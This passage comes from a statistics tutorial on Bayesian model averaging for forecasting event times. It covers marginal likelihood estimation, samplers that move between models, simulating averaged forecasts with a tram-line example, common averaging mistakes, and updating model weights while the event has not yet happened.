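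In the regression setting, the criterion behaves like a Bayes factor with g = n, a prior that holds as much information as a single observation. A forecaster who uses it therefore implicitly adopts roughly that prior. Kass and Raftery add that the approximation does not converge to the right Bayes factor even in very large samples, because the terms it drops do not shrink. They still consider it a reasonable guide to the strength of evidence, but that recommendation is weaker for someone who wants numerical weights, since an error of a factor of 2 in the Bayes factor can move a weight from 0.50 to 0.67.

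For event times, the forecaster also has to choose n. In survival data, some people are still alive when observation ends, so their times of death are unknown. Kass and Raftery cite work that counts only the deaths. In the liver disease trial, counting all 304 patients with complete records, instead of the 123 who died, would penalise each extra patient characteristic by a further factor of 1.6.

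### Estimating the integral by simulation

Simulation can estimate the marginal likelihood without assuming a particular shape for the posterior. The simplest way is to draw parameter values from the prior, calculate the likelihood for each and take the average. This is correct in principle but inefficient. With the wide prior for δ, only about 3 percent of draws fall near the peak of the likelihood. If four parameters had equally wide priors, fewer than one draw in a million would fall near the peak in all four, and the average would depend mostly on a few draws.

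Most Bayesian software produces draws from the posterior instead, usually by Markov chain Monte Carlo. This method moves step by step through the possible parameter values and visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. The harmonic mean estimator turns these draws into a marginal likelihood by using an identity:

1 / p(data | M) = the posterior average of 1 / p(data | θ, M)

The harmonic mean estimator became popular because it needs only the posterior draws the forecaster already has. But a single draw with a very low likelihood has a very large reciprocal, which can change the whole estimate. *19 dubious ways to compute the marginal likelihood of a phylogenetic tree* (2018), a comparison of methods for evolutionary trees, describes the estimator as having infinite variance.

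The harmonic mean can fail badly for the planner's jump model. Widening the prior for δ from ±0.5 to ±5 should divide the marginal likelihood by ten. The harmonic mean can reflect this drop only through posterior draws from the added range, where the likelihood is tiny and its reciprocal is enormous. These draws are so rare that no practical sample contains enough of them. The planner would therefore get almost the same estimate from both priors, and at least one of the estimates would be badly wrong.

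In 1995 Kass and Raftery thought the estimator unstable but often accurate enough for a rough reading of the evidence. Later assessments are harsher, and *Machine learning assisted Bayesian model comparison* (2021) warns that it "can fail catastrophically". That paper proposes using machine learning to find an approximation to the posterior, φ(θ), and then averaging φ(θ) divided by the product of the likelihood and the prior. If φ has thinner tails than the posterior, draws from the tails no longer dominate the average.

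Hu and McEwen use the repaired version to test alternative priors quickly. They keep the draws from one fit, resample them in proportion to the new prior divided by the old one, and recalculate the marginal likelihood. For a model of the early universe, testing two alternative priors took 10 and 30 minutes on one processor core, about 3,000 and 6,000 times faster than refitting the model. The method fails if the new prior favours values that are rare among the original draws, but a standard diagnostic flagged those cases in their tests.

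Bridge sampling combines draws from the posterior with draws from a second distribution, g(θ), which the forecaster chooses to resemble the posterior and whose density she can calculate exactly:

p(data | M) = (average over draws from g of h(θ) × p(data | θ, M) × p(θ | M)) / (average over posterior draws of h(θ) × g(θ))

The function h, the "bridge", gives most weight to the region where the two distributions overlap, so the tails matter much less than in the harmonic mean. The best choice of h depends on the marginal likelihood itself. *A Tutorial on Bridge Sampling* (2017) therefore starts from a guess, calculates an estimate, uses it to improve h and repeats until the estimate barely changes.

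Bridge sampling is a sensible default for the planner's levelling-off model, which has few parameters and no exact formula. The method needs many posterior draws for every candidate, and it becomes unreliable if g misses part of the posterior, such as a second peak. *Improving the Accuracy of Amortized Model Comparison with Self-Consistency* (2025) cites the computation these draws require as a reason to use "amortized" methods, which train a neural network on simulated datasets in advance so that it can compare models quickly on real ones.

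### Long lists of models

With two or three candidates, the forecaster can calculate every marginal likelihood. The liver disease trial has 15 optional variables and therefore 32,768 models, which is manageable if each marginal likelihood has a quick formula. With 40 variables, there would be about a trillion models, too many to calculate individually.

Occam's window shortens the list of models. The forecaster drops every model whose posterior probability is less than some fraction, often 1/20, of the best model's. In the liver disease trial, where the best model had a posterior probability of 17 percent, this rule would remove models below 0.85 percent. Sroka and colleagues describe an optional second rule, which also drops a model if a simpler version of it has a higher posterior probability. The forecaster then rescales the remaining weights so that they add up to 1.

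The rule takes no account of the models' predictions, which makes it risky for forecasts of dates. Suppose the best model has a weight of 0.60 and another has 0.02, so the window excludes the second. If the excluded model gives an 80 percent chance that the event never happens and all the others give 0.5 percent, the averaged chance is 2.1 percent with that model and 0.5 percent without it. Many small weights can also add up. In the liver trial, the ten most probable models had 62 percent of the probability between them and the tenth had only 3 percent, so the remaining 38 percent was spread over models with 3 percent or less each.

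Markov chain Monte Carlo model composition, or MC³, moves through the list of models at random instead of shortening it. At each step, the sampler proposes a neighbour of the current model, usually one with a single ingredient added or removed. If the neighbour has a higher posterior probability, the sampler moves there. If it is only a third as probable, the sampler moves with probability 1/3 and otherwise stays. Each step uses only a ratio of probabilities, so there is no need to calculate the denominator of Bayes' theorem, which is a sum over all the models. After many steps, the share of steps spent at each model estimates its posterior probability.

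The method still needs a marginal likelihood, exact or approximate, for every model it considers. *Introduction to Bayesian model averaging*, part of the manual for the statistics package Stata, distinguishes between probabilities calculated from a formula and those estimated by counting the sampler's visits to each model. The counts are reliable only if the sampler has run long enough. If two groups of good models have only poor models between them, the sampler may stay in one group and miss the other, so starting several runs from different models is worthwhile.

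### Drawing models and parameters together

A forecaster can avoid calculating marginal likelihoods by using a sampler that moves between models as well as parameter values. Each draw consists of a model and a value for each of its parameters. The share of draws from each model estimates that model's posterior probability, and the parameter values in those draws are samples from the model's posterior. The forecaster can use the draws directly to simulate event dates.

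The best-known method is reversible jump, which Peter Green introduced in 1995. The sampler sometimes proposes a jump to another model, with values for its parameters. It accepts or rejects the jump by comparing the likelihoods and priors at the current and proposed points, correcting for how it chose the new values. This correction keeps the comparison valid even when the models have different numbers of parameters.

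Good parameter values for a jump are hard to propose. Suppose the sampler jumps from the planner's exponential curve to a levelling-off curve with a ceiling of 1,000, and keeps the starting level of 21 and the growth rate of 0.27. The new curve gives 242 buses in year 10, when the actual count was about 300. The sampler will usually reject such a jump, although the levelling-off model fits well with a growth rate of 0.30. A sampler that rejects nearly every jump rarely changes model and estimates the weights poorly. The user therefore has to design jumps that adjust the other parameters to fit the new model.

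In *Sticky Manifold Piecewise Deterministic Monte Carlo for Bayesian Model Averaging*, Shiba, Hardcastle and Kamatani (2026) propose a sampler that does not need such jumps when the candidates are special cases of one larger family. For example, if the planner used the reciprocal of the ceiling as a parameter, exponential growth would be the special case where that parameter is zero. In the space of all parameter values, each special case forms a surface, such as a plane or a curved sheet. An ordinary sampler would cross these surfaces without spending any time on them, so the user first gives each one a positive prior probability.

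The sampler then moves continuously through the space, changing direction at random times. When it meets one of the surfaces, it sticks to it and moves along it, exploring the simpler model. After a random time, it leaves the surface and returns to the larger family. The rate at which it leaves depends on the priors and on its speed towards the surface, but not on the likelihood. Changing models therefore requires no extra calculation with the data, and the sampler never rejects a move between models. The share of time it spends on each surface estimates the posterior probability of the corresponding model.

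This design gives more accurate weights only in some cases. Shiba and colleagues ran six simulated tests in which the models differed in how many underlying components generated the data. In five, their sampler estimated the model probabilities more accurately than a reversible-jump sampler that moved the same way within each model. It was more accurate in only two when compared with a more conventional reversible-jump sampler using the best of several settings for each test.

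They also applied it to an event-time problem, estimating average survival over 30 years from the CLL-8 trial. The trial compared treatments for chronic lymphocytic leukaemia, with and without the drug rituximab. Its 810 patients were followed for at most four years, and 93 died in that time, so most of the forecast lies beyond the data. The larger family was the generalised gamma distribution, with parameters μ for location, σ for spread and λ for shape. The five candidates were this distribution and four special cases of it: the log-normal (λ = 0), the Weibull (λ = 1), the gamma (λ = σ) and the "ammag" (λ = 1/σ).

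The table gives the results of a separate fit to the control group, which did not receive rituximab. The weights in the first column use a prior probability of 20 percent for each model. Those in the second use 50 percent for the log-normal and 12.5 percent for each of the others, as if earlier studies had favoured the log-normal.

| Model | Weight, equal priors | Weight, log-normal favoured | Average survival over 30 years (95% interval) |
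|---|---|---|---|
| Log-normal | 11.7% | 34.3% | 17.2 years (14.2–20.1) |
| Weibull | 18.6% | 13.7% | 12.3 years (8.3–16.8) |
| Gamma | 13.2% | 10.1% | 12.4 years (9.0–16.4) |
| Ammag | 46.0% | 34.0% | 12.7 years (8.4–18.0) |
| Generalised gamma | 10.5% | 7.9% | 14.8 years (7.9–20.5) |
| Average, equal priors | | | 13.4 years (8.5–19.1) |
| Average, log-normal favoured | | | 14.3 years (8.7–19.6) |

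The generalised gamma can fit at least as well as any of its special cases, but it has the lowest weight in both columns because of the penalty for flexibility. The Bayes factor for the ammag over the log-normal is 46.0/11.7, or about 4. Giving the log-normal four times the ammag's prior probability almost cancels this, so both have a posterior probability of 34 percent.

The log-normal alone gives an interval 5.9 years wide, compared with 10.7 years for the equal-prior average. Averaging widened the forecast compared with each of the four simpler models, but the generalised gamma, the family that contains them, gives an interval of 12.7 years, wider than either average.

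The model priors also affected the estimated benefit of rituximab. When Shiba and colleagues modelled the two groups separately and favoured the log-normal for the control group only, the estimated gain in average survival fell from 3.6 years to 2.6. That change is small beside the 95 percent interval, which ran from a loss of about five years to a gain of about eleven. But funding bodies weigh a treatment's cost against its expected benefit. Shiba and colleagues judge that a difference of one year could be enough to change the decision at a threshold of £35,000 per year of healthy life, the figure they give for NICE, which advises the health service in England.

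## Drawing a model, then its parameters, then a date

The averaging formula combines the candidates' predictive distributions for the event time, but few models have a simple formula for that distribution. A forecaster can instead simulate the averaged forecast by drawing a model at random according to its posterior probability, then parameters for that model, then a date. She repeats this until the collected dates show the shape of the forecast.

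Suppose the bus planner also has to forecast when a proposed tram line will open. Three models fit the project's progress so far about equally well. Model A assumes that work continues at its present pace, and Model B assumes that it speeds up once the main contractor starts. Model C allows for the city cancelling the line. The planner gives the models equal prior probabilities, and their log marginal likelihoods are −100.00, −100.51 and −100.92. Subtracting the largest and taking exponentials gives 1, 0.60 and 0.40, which normalize to weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

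| Model | Weight | Chance of never opening | Median wait if it opens | Spread on the log scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 6 years | 0.3 |
| B | 0.3 | 0 | 3 years | 0.3 |
| C | 0.2 | 70% | 10 years | 0.4 |

The waits follow lognormal distributions, meaning their logarithms follow a bell curve. Model A's curve has a spread of 0.3, so about two thirds of its dates fall between 4.4 and 8.1 years from now.

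Each spread includes parameter uncertainty and random variation. In Model A, the posterior distribution for the logarithm of the median has a standard deviation of 0.18, and the opening date scatters around the median with a standard deviation of 0.24. Together they give √(0.18² + 0.24²) = 0.30. Model B has the same two components, and Model C has 0.24 and 0.32, which give 0.40. The chance of never opening under Model C is also an uncertain parameter, with a posterior average of 0.7.

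### The algorithm

1. Draw a model. Take a random number between 0 and 1, and choose A if it is below 0.5, B if it is between 0.5 and 0.8, and C if it is above 0.8.
2. Draw a set of parameters from that model's posterior distribution. If the planner fitted the model by Markov chain Monte Carlo, she can pick one of the stored draws at random.
3. Simulate an event time from the model with those parameters.
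4. Record the date, or record "never".
5. Return to step 1, and repeat perhaps 10,000 times.

The first four passes might look like this.

| Pass | Random number | Model | Parameters drawn | Recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | A | Median 6.5 years | 5.4 years |
| 2 | 0.62 | B | Median 2.7 years | 3.5 years |
| 3 | 0.91 | C | Chance of never 0.66, median 11 years | Never |
| 4 | 0.08 | A | Median 5.2 years | 6.1 years |

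For step 3, most software uses inverse transform sampling. It draws another random number u between 0 and 1 and finds the time at which the survival function falls to u. If Model A's median is exactly 6 years, a u of 0.32 gives a date 6.7 years away. If Model C's chance of never opening is 0.7, its survival function levels off at 0.7 and doesn't reach 0.32, so the same u gives "never".

The lognormal distribution has a convenient formula for this step, but many flexible survival models do not. Vervaart, Aas and colleagues (2023), in *General-Purpose Methods for Simulating Survival Data for Expected Value of Sample Information*, found that solving for the time numerically took more than 10,000 times as long as using a formula, even for a simple exponential model. They suggest calculating the survival function at regular intervals, such as once a year, and interpolating between those points.

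Vervaart and colleagues also describe how to exclude implausibly late dates by drawing u only from values above the survival function at some horizon. This suits human lifespans, since everyone dies eventually. If the planner used this method for the tram with a 50-year horizon, she would exclude every "never" from Model C and treat the line as certain to open. The 90th percentile of her averaged forecast would then fall from "never" to 10.7 years.

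### Why the recorded dates follow the averaged distribution

A pass records a date no later than t if it draws some model, then some parameters, and then a date no later than t. The probability of this is

P(recorded date ≤ t) = Σₖ p(Mₖ | data) × ∫ P(T ≤ t | θₖ, Mₖ) × p(θₖ | Mₖ, data) dθₖ

Step 1 supplies the model's weight, step 2 the posterior for its parameters, and step 3 the chance of an event by time t given the model and parameters. The right-hand side is the averaging formula, written for the probability of an event by time t instead of the density of its date. As the number of passes grows, the share of recorded dates up to t approaches this probability for every t.

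Putting all the dates into one pool averages over the models and parameters, so the planner does not have to do it separately. Shandross, Howerton and colleagues (2026), in *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health*, describe the same equivalence for disease forecasts, where pooling simulated outcomes from several models gives the weighted average of their probabilities, which statisticians call a linear pool.

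Recording which model produced each date can show which assumptions to check. About 16 percent of the planner's dates fall within three years, and 97 percent of those come from Model B. If an opening that early would cause problems, she should examine Model B's assumption about the contractor first.

In *Earthquake forecasting from paleoseismic records*, Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2024) forecast the date of the next large earthquake on 93 fault segments around the world. They fitted five models of the time between earthquakes to each segment, drew parameters from each model's posterior distribution and used them to simulate future earthquakes. They then combined the simulations using weights from the Watanabe–Akaike information criterion, which estimates how well a model predicts new data. They used these weights instead of posterior model probabilities, but the other steps are the same.

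Only 14 of the segments had records of more than ten earthquakes, and on 28 segments no model had a weight of 95 percent or more. On the Thousand Palms segment of California's San Andreas Fault, the best single model gave a 39 percent chance of a large earthquake within 50 years (95 percent interval: 33 to 45 percent). The averaged forecast was 40 percent (95 percent interval: 34 to 58 percent).

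### The forecast for the tram line

The planner's three models are simple enough to check the simulation by hand. For a lognormal wait with median m and spread σ, the chance of an event by time t is Φ(ln(t/m)/σ), where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard bell-curve variable is below z. The chances of an opening within five years are therefore:

- Model A: Φ(ln(5/6)/0.3) = Φ(−0.61) = 0.27
- Model B: Φ(ln(5/3)/0.3) = Φ(1.70) = 0.96
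- Model C: 0.3 × Φ(ln(5/10)/0.4) = 0.3 × Φ(−1.73) = 0.01

The averaged chance is 0.5 × 0.27 + 0.3 × 0.96 + 0.2 × 0.01, or about 0.43. The same calculation for other years gives the rest of the forecast.

| Open by | Model A | Model B | Model C | Averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 3 | 1% | 50% | under 1% | 16% |
| Year 5 | 27% | 96% | 1% | 43% |
| Year 8 | 83% | over 99% | 9% | 73% |
| Year 10 | 96% | over 99% | 15% | 81% |
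| Year 15 | over 99% | over 99% | 25% | 85% |
| Ever | 100% | 100% | 30% | 86% |

The averaged chance reaches 50 percent after about 5.6 years, so the median is close to Model A's 6 years. But the averaged forecast is much more spread out. Its 10th to 90th percentile range runs from 2.6 years to "never", compared with 4.1 to 8.8 years under Model A alone.

To find that range by simulation, the planner sorts her 10,000 results from earliest to latest, with "never" at the end. About 1,400 are "never", because Model C has a weight of 0.2 and the line has a 70 percent chance of never opening under that model. The 1,000th result is about 2.6 years, but the 9,000th is "never", since only about 8,600 results have a date.

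### Events that may never happen

Medical researchers use "cure models" for outcomes that some patients will never have. In *Modelling survival data to account for model uncertainty*, Thamrin, McGree and Mengersen (2013) averaged a cure model with two other models of survival in patients with lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system. The other two used Weibull distributions, under which everyone eventually has the event. In such an average, the chance that a patient never has the event is the cure model's weight multiplied by the share of patients it treats as cured.

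Even a small chance that the event never happens makes the average waiting time infinite, but software may still give a finite average. If the planner's program stops each simulation at year 50 and records unopened lines as 50, the average is 11.7 years. If it uses year 100 instead, the average is 18.7 years. If it drops the unopened lines, the average is 5.5 years, but this is only the average wait if the line does open.

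The planner can safely report the median along with the table of chances by year, although the median would be "never" if the chance of the line never opening were above one half. If she also reports the median wait given that the line opens, which is 5.0 years, she should include the 14 percent chance that it never opens.

Some decisions need an average, such as when the city pays for replacement buses every year until the tram opens. The planner can then calculate the average number of years without a tram over the next 20. This average is finite because no result can exceed 20, and it equals the area under the averaged survival function from year 0 to year 20. For the three models combined, it is 7.5 years.

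### When a growth curve crosses a threshold

The tram opens on a definite day, but the planner's other question, when the bus fleet will reach 900, could mean either when the underlying trend passes 900 or when a yearly count is first 900 or more.

The parameters drawn in step 2 determine the trend date. The exponential curve, a × e^(rt), passes 900 at t = ln(900/a)/r. The levelling-off curve, K / (1 + b × e^(−rt)), passes 900 at t = ln(900b/(K − 900))/r if its ceiling K is above 900. If K is 900 or lower, the planner records "never".

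To find the first count of 900 or more, she has to simulate the counts year by year until one reaches 900. The table shows the results for the levelling-off curve with a ceiling of 1,000, assuming each count scatters around the trend by 10 percent, independently of the other years.

| Year | Trend | Chance that this year's count is at least 900 | Chance of at least one such count so far |
|---|---|---|---|
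| 17 | 770 | 6% | 7% |
| 18 | 819 | 17% | 23% |
| 19 | 859 | 32% | 48% |
| 20 | 892 | 46% | 72% |
| 21 | 917 | 58% | 88% |

There is a 72 percent chance that at least one count has reached 900 by year 20, even though the trend is still below 900. The planner cannot get this figure from the forecasts for individual years, which give only a 46 percent chance that the count in year 20 is 900 or more. The difference is much smaller for exponential growth, because the trend rises so fast that the first count of 900 or more almost always comes in year 14 or 15.

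Whether the event ever happens can depend on how it is defined. If the ceiling is 890 buses, the trend never reaches 900. But after the fleet has levelled off, each yearly count has a 46 percent chance of being 900 or more, so one almost certainly will be eventually. If a grant depends on the published count, the planner should forecast the first count of 900 or more. If the scatter comes from counting errors and she needs to know when to build a larger depot, she should forecast the trend.

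Scatter may persist from one year to the next, so that one high count tends to follow another. The simulation then has to generate each count given the ones before it. *Scenario Analysis with Multivariate Bayesian Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes this approach for economic series, where the forecaster simulates a whole path, one value at a time, for each draw of the parameters.

### How many draws are enough

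A simulated forecast has random error because it uses a finite number of passes. If the true probability is p, an estimate from N independent passes has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/N). For the planner's 43 percent, this is 1.6 percentage points with 1,000 passes and 0.5 points with 10,000. Martin and colleagues note that such errors shrink with the square root of the number of draws, so halving the error takes four times as many draws.

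The formula assumes independent draws, but successive draws from a Markov chain tend to resemble one another and so carry less information. In one example, *Bayesian model averaging via mixture model estimation* (2017) runs 10,000 iterations and keeps only draws far enough apart to be almost independent.

Random error is most troublesome for models with small weights. Suppose the planner adds a Model D, with a weight of 0.002, that gives the tram a 90 percent chance of opening within a year, while the other models give it almost no chance. In 1,000 passes she would expect to draw Model D twice, but she would have a 14 percent chance of not drawing it at all. If she didn't draw it, her forecast would show almost no chance of an opening within a year.

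Fixing the number of draws from each model in advance removes the randomness of step 1. For his oil price forecast, Draper divided 100,000 simulated prices among 120 combinations of scenario and economic model in proportion to their weights. Each combination got between 400 and 3,200 draws, and he merged all the draws into a single sample. With 1,000 draws for the tram line, fixing the numbers in advance would reduce the standard error of the estimated chance of opening within five years from 1.6 percentage points to 1.1.

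Allocating draws in proportion to the weights still leaves Model D with only two. The planner can instead take the same number from every model, say 1,000, estimate each model's probabilities separately and then apply the weights:

P(T ≤ t) ≈ Σₖ p(Mₖ | data) × (share of model k's draws that are no later than t)

To calculate the median and other percentiles, she gives every recorded date from model k a weight of p(Mₖ | data)/1,000. She can also try different prior model probabilities without drawing new dates.

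Software may drop a low-weight model without making this obvious. *Model Weighting Methods* shows that the source code of brms, an R package, multiplies each model's weight by the total number of draws and rounds the result. If the result is zero, brms skips the model. By default, brms also uses stacking weights, so a user who wants posterior model probabilities has to request them.

More draws cannot correct an error in the weights. If the planner's estimate of Model C's log marginal likelihood were 0.5 too low, Model C's weight should be 0.29 instead of 0.20, and the chance that the tram never opens should be 20 percent instead of 14. An error of that size matters far more than whether the planner uses 10,000 draws or a million.

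### Four mistakes

Several shortcuts look like model averaging but produce a different forecast. The table shows what each would do to the tram forecast.

| Method | Open within 5 years | Median | 10% to 90% range | Never opens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct average | 43% | 5.6 years | 2.6 years to never | 14% |
| Averaging the parameters | 26% | 6.3 years | 4.0 years to never | 14% |
| Averaging the quantiles | 16% | never | 4.3 years to never | 70% |
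| Redrawing the model every year | 57% | 4.6 years | 2.6 to 7.6 years | almost 0% |
| Using best-fit parameters | 41% | 5.6 years | 2.7 years to never | 15% |

Taking weighted averages of the three models' parameters gives a median wait of 0.5 × 6 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.2 × 10 = 5.9 years, a spread of 0.32, and a 0.14 chance of never opening. Putting these values into a single lognormal model creates a fourth model that the planner has never compared with the data. It gives a 1.5 percent chance of an opening within three years, about a tenth of the correct figure, because averaging removes Model B's early dates.

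Parameters often have different meanings in different models, even when they share a name. In the planner's exponential curve, 0.27 is the growth rate in every year, whereas the 0.30 in her levelling-off curve describes growth only while the fleet is small. The brms package averages a parameter only if every model contains it or the user supplies a value for the models that lack it. A parameter can pass this check and still mean different things in different models.

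Averaging the models' dates or quantiles misstates the probabilities. A quantile is the date by which a model gives a stated probability, so the median is the 50 percent quantile. The 10 percent quantiles of the three models are 4.1, 2.0 and 8.4 years, and their weighted average is 4.3 years. The correct chance that the line opens within 4.3 years is 34 percent, not 10. Model C gives a 70 percent chance that the line never opens, so its quantiles above the 30 percent level are all "never", and so are the averages. The combined forecast therefore also gives a 70 percent chance of never opening, and would do so even if Model C had a weight of only 0.01.

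The planner might try to avoid this by averaging only the dates that apply if the line opens. She would get a median of 5.9 years and a range of 3.9 to 9.1 years. That range should contain 80 percent of the probability, but under the correct average it contains only 51 percent.

*Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty* (Howerton, Runge and colleagues, 2023) gives an example without infinite dates. Two forecasts of disease cases are bell curves, one centred on 100 with a standard deviation of 10 and the other on 120 with a standard deviation of 5. Averaging their quantiles with equal weights gives a bell curve centred on 110 with a standard deviation of 7.5, so its most likely outcome is fairly unlikely under both forecasts. Averaging their probabilities gives two peaks and a standard deviation of 12.7. *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression*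 (2021) shows the same contrast for another pair of bell curves, and adds that quantile averaging generally gives thinner tails than either original forecast.

Howerton and colleagues explain that quantile averaging treats the forecasts as noisy estimates of one true distribution, so the differences between them are errors to cancel out. *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026) describes the result as sharper, or more concentrated, than a linear pool. This can help because linear pools of short-term disease forecasts tend to be too wide, according to Shandross and colleagues. But posterior model probabilities describe rival explanations, and the formula assumes that one of them is right. If the city may cancel the tram, averaging that possibility with an opening in year 3 does not produce a better estimate of the date.

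**Redrawing the model at each time step.** Suppose the planner simulates the project one year at a time and draws a new model at the start of each year. Each year she has an 80 percent chance of drawing Model A or B, which both assume that the line will eventually open. A project that would be cancelled under Model C can therefore still open when she draws A or B in a later year, so the possibility of never opening disappears. By year 10, this simulation gives a 98 percent chance that the line has opened, compared with the correct 81 percent.

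The planner does not know which model is right, but the right model stays the same from year to year, so she should draw a model and its parameters once and keep them for the whole path. Averaging the models' yearly hazards with constant weights is the same mistake as redrawing the model each year, because each year without an opening should shift weight towards the models that predicted a longer wait. If she thinks the project could switch between fast and slow progress, she should add a candidate model that describes the switching.

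Fixing each model's parameters at their best-fit values, instead of drawing them in step 2, leaves only chance variation within each model. The spreads fall from 0.3 to 0.24 for Models A and B and from 0.4 to 0.32 for Model C. The middle of the forecast barely changes, but the chance of an opening within two years falls from 2.7 to 1.4 percent.

Using the most probable value instead of the posterior average can misstate the chance of never opening. If Model C's posterior for that chance is a beta distribution with parameters 7 and 3, the average is 0.70 but the most probable value is 0.75, and using 0.75 raises the model-averaged chance of never opening to 15 percent. The error can be much worse when the data contain no cancellations. If ten similar projects all opened, the best-fit chance of cancellation is zero, whereas a uniform prior gives the next project a 1 in 12 chance of being cancelled.

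Draper accepts the shortcut for large samples, because parameter uncertainty shrinks as data accumulate while the randomness of the outcome remains. With four times as much data, the parameter part of Model A's spread would fall to about 0.09, and ignoring it would reduce the total only from 0.26 to 0.24. The shortcut is riskier for growth curves, because the effect of an error in the growth rate increases with time. If the exponential growth rate is wrong by 0.01 per year, the forecast count is off by about 1 percent after one year and about 10 percent after ten.

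## Updating the forecast while the event has not happened

Suppose five years pass and the tram line has still not opened. The planner has learned something from this, because her models disagreed about it in advance. Model B gave a 96 percent chance of an opening by now, Model A gave 27 percent and Model C gave 1 percent. The probability that a model gave to five years without an opening is its survival function at year 5, and Bayes' theorem uses that probability like any other likelihood:

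p(Mₖ | data, T > t) = p(Mₖ | data) × Sₖ(t) / Σⱼ p(Mⱼ | data) × Sⱼ(t)

Sₖ(t) is model k's survival function, averaged over the uncertainty in the model's parameters. The planner multiplies each model's weight by its Sₖ(t), then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1.

| | Today | Year 5, not open | Year 8, not open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of Model A | 50% | 63% | 32% |
| Weight of Model B | 30% | 2% | under 1% |
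| Weight of Model C | 20% | 34% | 68% |
| Chance of never opening | 14% | 24% | 52% |

Model A gains weight at first because most of the dates it predicted are still in the future, while most of Model B's have passed. By year 8, most of Model A's dates have passed too, and the weight moves to Model C, which allows for cancellation. The averaged forecast now gives the event less than an even chance of ever happening, so its median is "never".

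If the planner kept her 10,000 simulated dates, she can make the same update by deleting every date that has passed. About 5,750 results remain at year 5 and 2,670 at year 8, and each model's share of them is its new weight. Deleting dates also updates the parameters within each model. Under Model C, for example, the chance of never opening rises from 70 to 77 percent by year 8. If few results remain after a long wait, she will need to simulate more.

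### Two constant hazards

The averaged hazard can fall even if no model's hazard does. For example, suppose two models start with equal weights, one with a constant hazard of 1 percent a year and the other with 10 percent. After 20 years without the event, their survival probabilities are e^(−0.2), or 0.82, and e^(−2), or 0.14. Dividing each by their sum gives new weights of 0.86 and 0.14. The averaged hazard is now 0.86 × 1 + 0.14 × 10, or about 2.3 percent a year, down from 5.5 percent at the start.

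| Years without the event | Weight of 1% model | Weight of 10% model | Averaged hazard | Chance of the event in the next 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 5.5% | 36% |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 3.6% | 25% |
| 20 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 2.3% | 17% |
| 40 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 1.2% | 11% |

The speed of the fall depends on how much the models disagree. If wₖ(t) is model k's updated weight, hₖ(t) its hazard and h(t) the averaged hazard, then

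h′(t) = Σₖ wₖ(t) hₖ′(t) − Σₖ wₖ(t) [hₖ(t) − h(t)]²

The first sum is the average change in the models' own hazards, which is zero here. The second is the variance of the hazards across the models. At the start, each hazard is 4.5 percentage points from the average, so the variance is 0.045², or about 0.002. The averaged hazard therefore falls by about 0.2 percentage points a year. If the models' own hazards are rising, as they do when the bus fleet approaches 900, the first sum can exceed the second, and the averaged hazard can rise even while the event has not happened.

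The same effect appears in equipment failures. In *Theoretical Explanation of Observed Decreasing Failure Rate*, Frank Proschan (1963) studied the air-conditioning systems of a fleet of Boeing 720 jets. The pooled times between failures suggested that a system became less likely to fail the longer it had run, the opposite of what wear would cause. Proschan proposed that each plane had a roughly constant failure rate but that the rates differed between planes, so the systems that had run for a long time without failing came mostly from the reliable planes.

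Proschan's fleet contained planes with different failure rates, but the forecaster has only one event, with one hazard that she doesn't know. When her averaged hazard falls from 5.5 to 2.3 percent, she has learned that the event's hazard was probably low all along, not that the event has become less likely to happen in a given year.

### Counting the quiet period once

The forecaster should multiply by the survival function only for event-free time that her model weights do not already account for. Statisticians who fit survival models usually include people who have not had the event, and each such person contributes to the likelihood the probability of surviving until the last observation. Likewise, if the planner refits her tram models in year 5 and tells the software that the line is still closed, the new posterior model probabilities already include Sₖ(5). If the line is still closed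 in year 8, she should multiply each probability by Sₖ(8)/Sₖ(5), which is model k's probability of three more years without an opening.

In the two-hazard example, a forecaster who counted the same 20 quiet years twice would get weights of 0.97 and 0.03 and an averaged hazard of 1.2 percent, which are the correct figures for 40 quiet years.

The mistake is harder to spot when the quiet period is implicit in other data. A count of 300 buses already shows that the fleet hasn't reached 900, so the bus planner shouldn't multiply by another factor for that fact. Prior probabilities can also reflect the quiet period, for example if a forecaster gives the 10 percent model a low prior because "it would have happened by now".

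### Weights that differ between patients

Doctors who follow a patient usually know that the patient is still well and have repeated measurements. Rizopoulos, Hatfield and colleagues (2013), in *Combining Dynamic Predictions from Joint Models for Longitudinal and Time-to-Event Data*, used both kinds of information to update the model weights separately for each patient. Their data came from 286 people who received a human tissue valve in the heart at a Dutch hospital between 1987 and 2008. Such valves degenerate, and 125 of the patients died or needed another operation during follow-up. The hospital recorded 1,241 measurements of the aortic gradient, the pressure difference across the valve.

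They fitted five "joint models", each of which describes the path of a patient's gradient and the hazard of reoperation or death together. All five used the same kind of flexible curve for the gradient but linked it to the hazard differently:

- M1 used the gradient's current level.
- M2 used its current level and how fast it was changing.
- M3 used the total area under its curve since the operation.
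- M4 used a similar area but gave recent values more weight.
- M5 used the numbers that describe how the patient's curve differs from the average curve.

Rizopoulos and colleagues gave the models equal prior probabilities. To weight the models for a patient at time t, they multiplied each model's prior by its marginal likelihood for the other patients and by the probability it gave to this patient's measurements so far and survival to time t. They made new predictions after every visit for three patients left out of the fit. Leaving them out avoided counting their data twice.

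For all three patients, the weights of M1, M4 and M5 were almost zero at every visit. The larger weight switched repeatedly between the other two models. These are the weights for one patient, a 64-year-old woman, at her first five measurements.

| Years since operation | Weight of M2 (level and rate of change) | Weight of M3 (total area) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.9 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| 3.9 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
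| 4.9 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| 7.0 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 8.4 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The first swings hardly affected her forecast, because all five models predicted similar survival after her first two measurements. Their predictions differed more at later visits, and most for a 39-year-old man whose gradient rose steeply.

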